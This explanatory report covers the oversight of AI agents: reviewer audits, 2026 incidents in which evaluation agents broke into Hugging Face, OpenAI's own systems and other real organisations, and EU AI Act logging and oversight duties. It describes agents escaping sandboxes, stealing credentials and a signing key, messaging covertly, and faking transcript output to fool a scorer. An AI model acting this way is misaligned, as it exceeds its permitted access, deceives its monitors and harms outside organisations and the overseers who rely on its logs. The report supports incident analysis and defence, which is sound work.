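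An AI reviewer may also lack the context to judge whether a change is what the user wanted, as in the three YoloFS tasks where the agent accepted the damage. It seems better to have AI look for coding errors and people check the purpose and consequences of a change than to leave both jobs to either one.

### Testing reviewers on completed runs

To check an agent's work, people need to understand what it did. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a way to test this understanding at companies that develop AI. An independent auditor would pick a piece of research and ask the staff responsible to explain how it works, why they made the main decisions and what the results were. The staff could use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or answer for them. If they failed, the company would have to pause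 any release that depends on the work until they understood it.

An operator could adapt this into a test in which reviewers reconstruct an agent's completed runs:

1. Choose some runs at random and add a few in which the agent did something hard to undo.
2. Ask someone who isn't taking the test to write an answer key, using logs from the services the agent changed.
3. Give the reviewer the original request, the audit record and the list of changes, but not the agent's summary.
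4. Ask the reviewer to write a timeline of what the agent changed, which credentials it used, what information it sent out, and whether it went beyond the request.
5. Compare the timeline with the answer key, noting omissions, false alarms and the time it took.

The operator should weigh each action a reviewer misses by its consequences. A reviewer who reconstructed the wholesaler's run from the file server and database logs could account for 890 of the 900 actions but would miss the 10 emails, the only actions that nobody could reverse. If every reviewer misses the emails, the operator should add the mail server's log to the audit record. If only one does, that reviewer may need more training or time.

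Some runs can contain planted errors, as in the astrophysics test. The operator should plant them in copies, so that a missed error can't reach real customers, and include enough clean runs to reveal reviewers who raise too many false alarms.

The number of runs to test depends on how common failures are. If reviewers would fail on a share *f* of all runs, the chance that a random sample of *n* runs reveals at least one failure is

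1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

Bodkin and colleagues use this reasoning to plan their audits. A 99% chance of finding at least one failure takes 17 audits if people would fail a quarter of them, and 90 if people would fail only 5%. When failure rates are low, the researchers therefore advise auditors to look for warning signs as well as sampling at random.

Finding one failure takes fewer tests than measuring how often failures happen. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the measured rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 48% to 85%. An operator with so few results shouldn't rank reviewers by them. Bodkin and colleagues also advise against using failed audits in performance reviews or for discipline.

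People may read more carefully when they know they are being tested. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more thoroughly. Regular tests could therefore improve everyday review, but they could also make it look better than it is. To reduce this effect, the operator can tell reviewers that tests will happen without saying which runs are tests. The operator can also allow the usual time for each test, because a reviewer who gets two hours for a test and ten minutes for a real run will probably do much better on the test.

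## Agents that reached real systems in 2026 and how their operators found out

In 2026, agents got into the live systems of several outside organisations, and the companies running the agents found out days or months later. A developer reviewing a pull request, by contrast, already knows that an agent has changed something.

| Incident | When the agents acted | When the developer found out | Delay | Disclosure |
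|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 9 days from the start | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | About 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | 30 July |
| OpenAI: an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | About 6 to 11 weeks | 10 September |

The first two incidents happened during cybersecurity evaluations, in which a developer measures how well a model can break into computers. Evaluators switch off some of the usual safeguards to see the model's full ability, so they depend on a sandbox to keep the agent away from real targets.

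### Hugging Face noticed first

Hugging Face runs a platform where people publish AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents broke into part of its production systems on Saturday 11 July and stayed until Monday 13 July, when Hugging Face's security team cut their network access. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's own monitoring detected the attack. A language model sorts the company's security alerts, and several alerts together pointed to an intruder. The company could tell that the intruder was a system of AI agents, but not which model the system used or who was running it.

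Hugging Face might have reacted sooner. It published a timeline on 27 July, which the IT company noze summarises in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Several security tools picked up signs of the attack while it was under way, but Hugging Face didn't rank these signs as urgent or connect them in time. The agents had nearly 58 hours between their first confirmed success, on Saturday at 04:38 UTC, and their last recorded action, on Monday at 14:14 UTC. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

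OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer, to ask whether the attacker had reached its data. Three days later, while investigating an alert in its own systems, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored with another online service. It asked Hugging Face to replace them and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Willison (2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*) identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI discovered its responsibility. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its records. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role the next day.

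### Three earlier warnings at OpenAI

According to the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI had noticed some of its agents' behaviour weeks before the attack. The agents could install software from a shared internal server. From May, they also used it to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had not intended them to communicate. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the server for messages and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI mentions no response at the time.

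On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected an agent scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scan to an evaluation and found the message board. The alert came a day after the agents gained administrator rights on the server, which was early enough to be useful, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

The agents then sent the server so much traffic that it failed late on 4 July. The investigation the next day found that they had taken control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, kept a copy of its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement, which went online at 01:16 on 6 July. OpenAI resumed the evaluations on 7 July. It had blocked the routes to the internet that it knew about, but by 00:06 on 8 July agents had found another route through the replacement server and reached the internet.

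The leaders in charge of incident response still didn't know about the message board, even though responders had found it on 27 June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these episodes as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response. That concession seems too mild for 27 June, when responders already knew which evaluation was responsible and what its agents were doing. Most of the delay after that date came from the decision to let the evaluation continue.

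### Five and a half hours to start stopping the agents

After losing access to Hugging Face, agents continued to break into OpenAI's own research systems. A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 on 19 July, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring. An agent with these might be able to interfere with the monitoring, which would then no longer be a control outside the agent's reach.

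At 16:48, an agent created an administrator account on the package server, and responders deleted it about eight hours later. They also removed 22 administrator accounts made by agents, shut down six programs that agents had started, and disabled 311 storage areas used for the message board. They blocked the evaluation from running again, initially cut off all outgoing network access for research agents, and removed the package server from that environment.

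On 13 July, agents stole the key that the server used to sign credentials. Six days later, agents in another evaluation found the stolen key and used it to make themselves a new administrator credential, which the server accepted. Deleting the accounts would not have locked the agents out, so OpenAI had to make sure that no server would trust the old key.

OpenAI also withdrew the internal research model responsible for most of the attack. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work involving that family of models, but on 29 July OpenAI found another version still in use and shut it down. The inventory was incomplete, which can also leave work running after a revocation.

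### What the companies rebuilt and what they couldn't recover

Hugging Face fixed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It also began replacing others as a precaution. OpenAI wiped and reinstalled the machines it knew were compromised, and started rebuilding their whole cluster, including its database and storage. Rebuilding takes longer than restoring a recent checkpoint, but a checkpoint made during the attack could contain the agents' accounts and programs.

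Hugging Face had little data to restore. According to noze, Hugging Face's review found that the agents had read an internal database without changing it, and that the company's published software was intact. The agents had also accessed five datasets containing solutions to cybersecurity tests.

The lasting damage was the exposure of confidential information. OpenAI reports that agents downloaded four private code repositories. After saving copies as evidence, OpenAI began removing the files the agents had left on the outside service, but neither company can take back information that the agents passed through public websites. Replacing the stolen credentials did make any copies of them useless.

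### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from 9 to 13 July. The investigators started with logs from an outside computing service that the agents had used as a base, then matched the entries with Hugging Face's own records, according to the company's explanation quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The agents had full control of their part of the outside service and may have been able to delete some entries, so the true total may be higher.

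The busiest day was Saturday 11 July, with 7,677 recorded actions, or about 320 an hour. The total includes two days of preparation before the agents got into Hugging Face, so it doesn't measure how much they did there.

A complete log can still be hard to read. The agents had encoded much of their traffic, so a plain-text search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators later recovered by decoding it. Hugging Face used language models to decode the traffic and assemble the timeline in hours instead of days.

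The company first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines, and this also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. Other operators could avoid this delay by testing a model on old attack logs before an incident.

### What METR's review established

OpenAI invited outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They conclude that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that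 about 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

About 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the two models as comparable in scale.

The reviewers worked mainly from two sets of records.

| Record | Contents | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Main message board | 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files | Leaves out messages sent elsewhere; OpenAI copied it only on 20 July |
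| Transcripts of agents' runs | About 1,300 transcripts with the models' written reasoning | Most lack a small part of the run; about 7% contain faked output |

To test whether the transcripts were complete, the reviewers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had sent each one. They estimate that the transcripts contain a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They found no agent that had succeeded in deleting messages, but they can't rule out deletions because OpenAI copied the board a day after agents had gained wide control over the computers that stored it.

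The faked output is a more serious problem for anyone who relies on an audit record. Some agents found a way to make a transcript show one command while another ran. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" printed "SPOOFTEST". The agents were trying to fool the evaluation's automatic scorer, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. The reviewers found such tests in at least 96 transcripts. All the tests they found were small and obvious, and they acknowledge that they could have missed subtler ones.

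OpenAI, by contrast, writes that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI means only attempts to edit a log afterwards. The reviewers saw no such attempt succeed. But an agent that controls the machine whose output is logged can falsify that output without editing the log. An operator can catch this by comparing the transcript with records from the service the agent acted on.

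OpenAI and the reviewers also explain the attack differently. OpenAI says the agents were looking for the solutions to their test tasks. The reviewers believe the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked, because many had tasks that couldn't be solved as intended. An operator who accepted OpenAI's explanation might protect the answers but leave the scorer's code exposed.

### What the review couldn't establish

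The reviewers couldn't read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis. It produced well over a thousand pages, which was also too much to check properly. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The same model had also powered some of the attacking agents, and the reviewers say they might not have noticed if it had lied to them.

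OpenAI set the limits of the review. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under review as 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues write that it officially began on 26 June, though nearly all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later. The review therefore contains little about the 27 June alert and nothing about the 19 July break-in at OpenAI. The reviewers also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had got into its systems, or whether its planned repairs would help.

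The reviewers took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their text, but they say it removed nothing important without a note in the report. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, blames OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wants investigators to have the kind of access that US transport-accident investigators get. The counts of agents and messages are still well supported, because they come from records the reviewers examined themselves.

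### Six runs out of 141,006

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company began the check on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By the next day, it had identified three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. It notified the three organisations on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

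Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. This happened in four separate runs, and in each one the model recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real but continued. In another incident, a newer model realised that its target was real and stopped on its own.

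Anthropic already had the transcripts of these runs, but nobody had checked them for this problem. The company says that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that monitoring the logs live would have revealed the problem sooner.

Occasional spot checks would probably have missed the incidents. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs, and six were involved in them. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including at least one of the six, and a reviewer would have had to read more than half of the runs for a 99% chance. To find such rare events, an operator needs software that searches every run for signs of trouble, such as a connection to an outside address, and people to check the results.

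The access to the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, also took a long time to come to light. It happened on 18 June. OpenAI learned of it in August and reported it on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

### Outsiders who stopped an agent's code

In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, an outside software maintainer rejected an agent's malicious code. The agent could propose a change to the project, but only a maintainer could accept it, so the decision was an outside control. One rejection can't show how often maintainers would catch such code, and routine code review misses many defects.

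A rejection may also come too late. At Hugging Face, an agent opened a draft pull request in a private repository on 13 July. It was closed without being merged, but opening it had already triggered automated checks that ran the agent's code. A project that relies on its maintainers to review changes should not let these checks run unfamiliar code with access to anything valuable until a person has looked at the code.

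In the third Anthropic incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. PyPI's automated security systems removed it after about an hour, without help from Anthropic. By then, 15 real computers had run the package, and Claude had used credentials stolen from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. Removing the package prevented more downloads, but the security company still had to deal with the break-in.

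### New alerts and access limits

OpenAI has changed how it monitors its agents and what they can reach. It is extending a system that reads models' written reasoning and tool calls, and aims to cover every model connected to tools. It wants the system to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

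If staff meet both targets, they will decide to pause within an hour of the system detecting a problem, compared with five and a half hours on 19 July. At the average rate recorded on 11 July, agents would take about 320 actions in an hour and about 1,800 in five and a half. The hour doesn't include the time before the system detects the problem or the time a shutdown takes. OpenAI is still developing a tool to stop all evaluations of one type at once, and another to stop an evaluation automatically if nobody answers an alert.

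The rule about pausing may matter more than the speed. On 27 June, the staff knew the alert was genuine but let the evaluation continue. Under the new rule, they would be expected to pause it, if the rule also covers alerts from ordinary security tools.

OpenAI now runs high-risk agents in virtual machines behind two separate network barriers. It no longer lets them reach the internet, either directly or through another service, but provides a store of saved web pages for tasks that need it. It is also adding decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them. Anthropic plans to monitor evaluation transcripts continuously and check its outside partners more rigorously.

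OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also says a second model, which reviews risky tool calls in its coding product, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI tested. Both claims come from OpenAI's own checks on an incident it had already studied, and the company doesn't give a false alarm rate.

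The published independent work doesn't show whether the changes are effective. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to confirm its main findings about the incident, and METR's review didn't cover the changes. Anthropic has said it plans to work with METR on an independent review of its own incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to examine whether a developer's planned fixes address the causes, work that could take weeks or months.

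An outside evaluator could test the new alerts more quickly. It could have a harmless agent cross a forbidden boundary at a time the staff don't know in advance, preferably on a weekend, and measure how long they take to stop it.

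## What the EU AI Act requires of human oversight and logs

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI set its own targets for noticing and pausing a dangerous agent. The European Union's AI Act will make some oversight compulsory, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These systems will need automatic logs, people who can override or reverse their output, and a way to stop them. Of the three powers, the Act requires inspection most clearly. It requires restoration and revocation only in part, because its articles on logs and oversight don't mention backups or credentials.

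The duties fall on providers and deployers. According to the definitions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and markets it or puts it to use under its own name. A deployer uses the system for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. If a retailer buys an AI recruitment agent from a software company, the software company is the provider and the retailer is the deployer.

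### Which agents are high-risk

The Act's definition of an AI system covers software that works with some autonomy and whose output can influence "physical or virtual environments". That is broad enough to include agents, but most agents won't be high-risk.

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) summarises the two annexes that list high-risk uses. Annex III covers areas such as recruitment, credit scoring, life and health insurance, education, biometrics, critical infrastructure, law enforcement, migration and justice. Annex I covers products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, and AI used as a safety component in them. Article 6 exempts some systems that play only a minor part in an Annex III area, such as performing a narrow procedural task.

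| What the agent does | Probably high-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks job applicants | Yes | Annex III includes recruitment |
| Sets the price of a person's health insurance | Yes | Annex III includes it |
| Controls a lift's emergency brake | Yes | Annex I includes lifts |
| Writes code and can reach a production database | No | Neither annex lists software development |
| Tidies a wholesaler's customer records | No | Neither annex lists it |
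| Books gym classes for its user | No | Neither annex lists it, and the use is personal |

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply these lists. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, a system's intended purpose determines its class under the guidelines, even if nobody has used the system yet. How much an agent can access therefore doesn't determine its class. An agent that ranks applicants is probably high-risk even if it can't change any files. The agents that deleted Lemkin's and PocketOS's databases probably weren't high-risk, although both destroyed a business's live data.

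An agent outside the class can also harm people who never chose to use it. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve gym sessions earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal.

The draft guidelines treat human oversight as a legal requirement for high-risk systems, so a recruitment agent remains high-risk even if a person approves its decisions. Splitting the work between several agents doesn't change that classification. Enzai, which sells software for managing AI compliance, quotes a passage that covers agents whose "linked actions" together serve a high-risk purpose. If one agent collects applications, another summarises them and a third ranks them, all three belong to one high-risk system.

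### What the logs have to record

The European Commission's text of *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help the provider and deployer monitor the system, and events that help identify risks or substantial changes to it.

Article 12 requires specific log entries only for remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces on camera with a database. The logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and who verified the result. Providers of other high-risk systems must work out which events are relevant.

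Suppose the retailer's agent reads 400 job applications and emails 300 rejections. A log that lists only the time and recipient of each email might satisfy a lenient reading of Article 12. A reviewer trying to find out why the agent rejected a qualified applicant would also need to know what the agent read and which tools it called.

Article 12 does not require providers to prevent an agent from altering its own log. A provider could give the agent write access to the log and still meet the article's wording, though the Act's separate cybersecurity requirements might rule this out.

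*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors isn't enough to comply when people and AI share high-risk work. Many serious failures, according to the paper, come from unclear roles, poor delegation or a breakdown in oversight. The retailer's log might show that a recruiter approved the rejections at 10:14 but not whether she had opened any of the applications. Such a log would explain little, but it is less certain that Article 12 requires more, because it explicitly mentions the people who check results only in its rules for biometric systems.

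### Reversing an output and pressing stop

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" the output and interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

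These powers work well for a system that only makes recommendations. If the agent only ranks applicants, the recruiter can ignore the ranking. If it has also emailed the rejections, she can change an applicant's status back to "shortlisted" but can't recall the email. If the email itself counts as the output, no design could make that output fully reversible.

A stop must halt the system "in a safe state". If the recruiter presses the button while the mail service still holds 60 of the 300 rejections in a queue, those 60 go through anyway, like the conference hall booking. Arguably, a state with 60 wrong emails about to go out isn't safe. But Article 14 doesn't define a safe state or mention other services, so a provider could argue that stopping the program is enough.

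Remote biometric identification is the only use for which Article 14 requires people to check a result before anyone acts on it. Two competent people must separately confirm a match, unless EU or national law considers this disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum. Providers of other high-risk systems can include advance approval in their oversight measures, but the article doesn't require it.

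### Who oversees the agent and who keeps the logs

The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires the deployer to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior employee who needs a manager's permission to stop the agent would not qualify. The article sets no limit on how many decisions one person may oversee, though "support" could arguably include enough time to do the job.

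The deployer must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk, it must suspend use and, "without undue delay", inform the authorities and the provider or distributor. Suspension is the closest these articles come to revocation, but they don't require the deployer to cancel the agent's credentials, so a retailer could stop using its recruitment agent and leave the key to the company's email account valid.

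Deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it, unless another law provides otherwise. Article 19 sets the same minimum for providers. If the software company hosts the recruitment agent and holds the only log, the duty to keep it therefore falls on that company. Neither duty seems to cover the mail service's record of what it sent, which an investigator may need in order to verify the agent's log.

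Keeping logs for six months would have been long enough for the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents of 2026, where the longest delay before discovery was about 16 weeks. It might be too short for recruitment, because an applicant who challenges a rejection after eight months could find that the retailer has already deleted the log.

The duty to keep a log doesn't require anyone to read it. The duty to monitor the agent could, for instance if the provider's instructions tell the deployer to review the log every week. Without such an instruction, the deployer could monitor the agent in some other way and delete the log unread after six months.

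### Application dates and missing standards

None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The original deadlines were in August 2026 and August 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

Two reasons for the delay were late harmonised standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Harmonised standards are European technical standards that companies can follow to show that they comply with a law. Legal 500 points out that the new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the standards still aren't ready.

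These rules generally don't cover a high-risk system put on the market before the date they start to apply to it, unless its design later changes significantly. A provider could release a recruitment agent in November 2027 and avoid Article 14 for a while. Developers update agents often, so how long the exemption lasts may depend largely on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant design change.

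Official guidance is also incomplete. The European Commission's draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk aren't binding, and EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a newsletter, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The Commission intends to publish further guidelines on what providers and deployers of high-risk systems have to do. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has already issued its own guideline on Article 14.

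### Guidance written for agents

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies wrote their May 2026 guidance specifically for agents. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but the guidance is not binding. The EU AI Act allows an agent to rank job applicants or price health insurance if the provider and deployer meet its conditions. An organisation that followed the guidance strictly would probably not use an agent for either task.

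| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Australian Signals Directorate |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Automatic logs, with a minimum of six months' storage | Comprehensive logs that the agent can't write to, with no minimum period |
| Rollback | People can reverse an output | People can reverse a finished task, and operators can return to an earlier version of the agent |
| Revocation | A stop procedure, and suspension of use if there is a risk | Credentials that expire when the job ends, and a permission check at every request |
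| Approval in advance | Two people confirm a biometric match | A person approves any high-impact action |

On rollback, the guidance advises organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to put reversibility ahead of efficiency. Its most specific advice is that operators should be able to return the agent to "known-good agent behaviours". This would replace a faulty version of the recruitment agent but wouldn't restore the applicants' records. The guidance has no comparable advice on backing up the data an agent changes.

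The advice on revocation goes much further than the Act. Operators should keep a registry of approved agents, regularly compare it with the agents that are running, and refuse access to any agent or key that isn't in it. This comparison might have helped OpenAI find the remaining version of its withdrawn research model sooner.

Agents also shouldn't be able to extend their own privileges. Any authority they pass to another agent needs an expiry time and a record of who granted it, which would help an operator find every permission to withdraw. But the guidance doesn't cover confirming that work already waiting at other services has stopped. The retailer could follow all the advice on credentials, and the mail service might still send the 60 queued rejections.

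Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, in a standard for government bodies, recommends kill switches and rollback to "restore the last known safe state". It also warns that an agent can keep its access if nobody decommissions it properly.

### The argument over flexible wording

General wording is practical in a law that covers both lifts and recruitment software. An immediate halt may be right for an agent that is sending emails but could trap a lift's passengers between floors, so a "safe state" has to mean something different in each case. A strict duty to make every action reversible would also stop an agent from sending any email. A detailed list of controls written in 2024, when the EU published the Act, would probably have missed the staging systems and fences that researchers described in 2026. Under the general wording, a provider can use these to meet the requirement of effective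 oversight without waiting for a new law.

The drawback is that providers decide, at least at first, how much oversight and logging is enough. Article 14's powers apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and providers have to build oversight measures into a system only "when technically feasible". A provider could install a button that stops only its own program, and not learn that this was inadequate until an authority or a court disagreed. Careful providers can't be sure that a detailed log is necessary, and a competitor with a sparse one has lower costs.

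This uncertainty is especially serious for agents, because the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners consider agent security standards immature. The best remedy is probably to leave the Act general and put measurable tests in the standards and guidelines. These could require a provider to show that the agent can't alter its log, list the actions that nobody can reverse, and measure how long each connected service keeps acting on the agent's requests after someone presses stop. The retailer would then know before buying the agent that queued rejections still go out after a stop, and could ask for a mail service that lets it cancel them.
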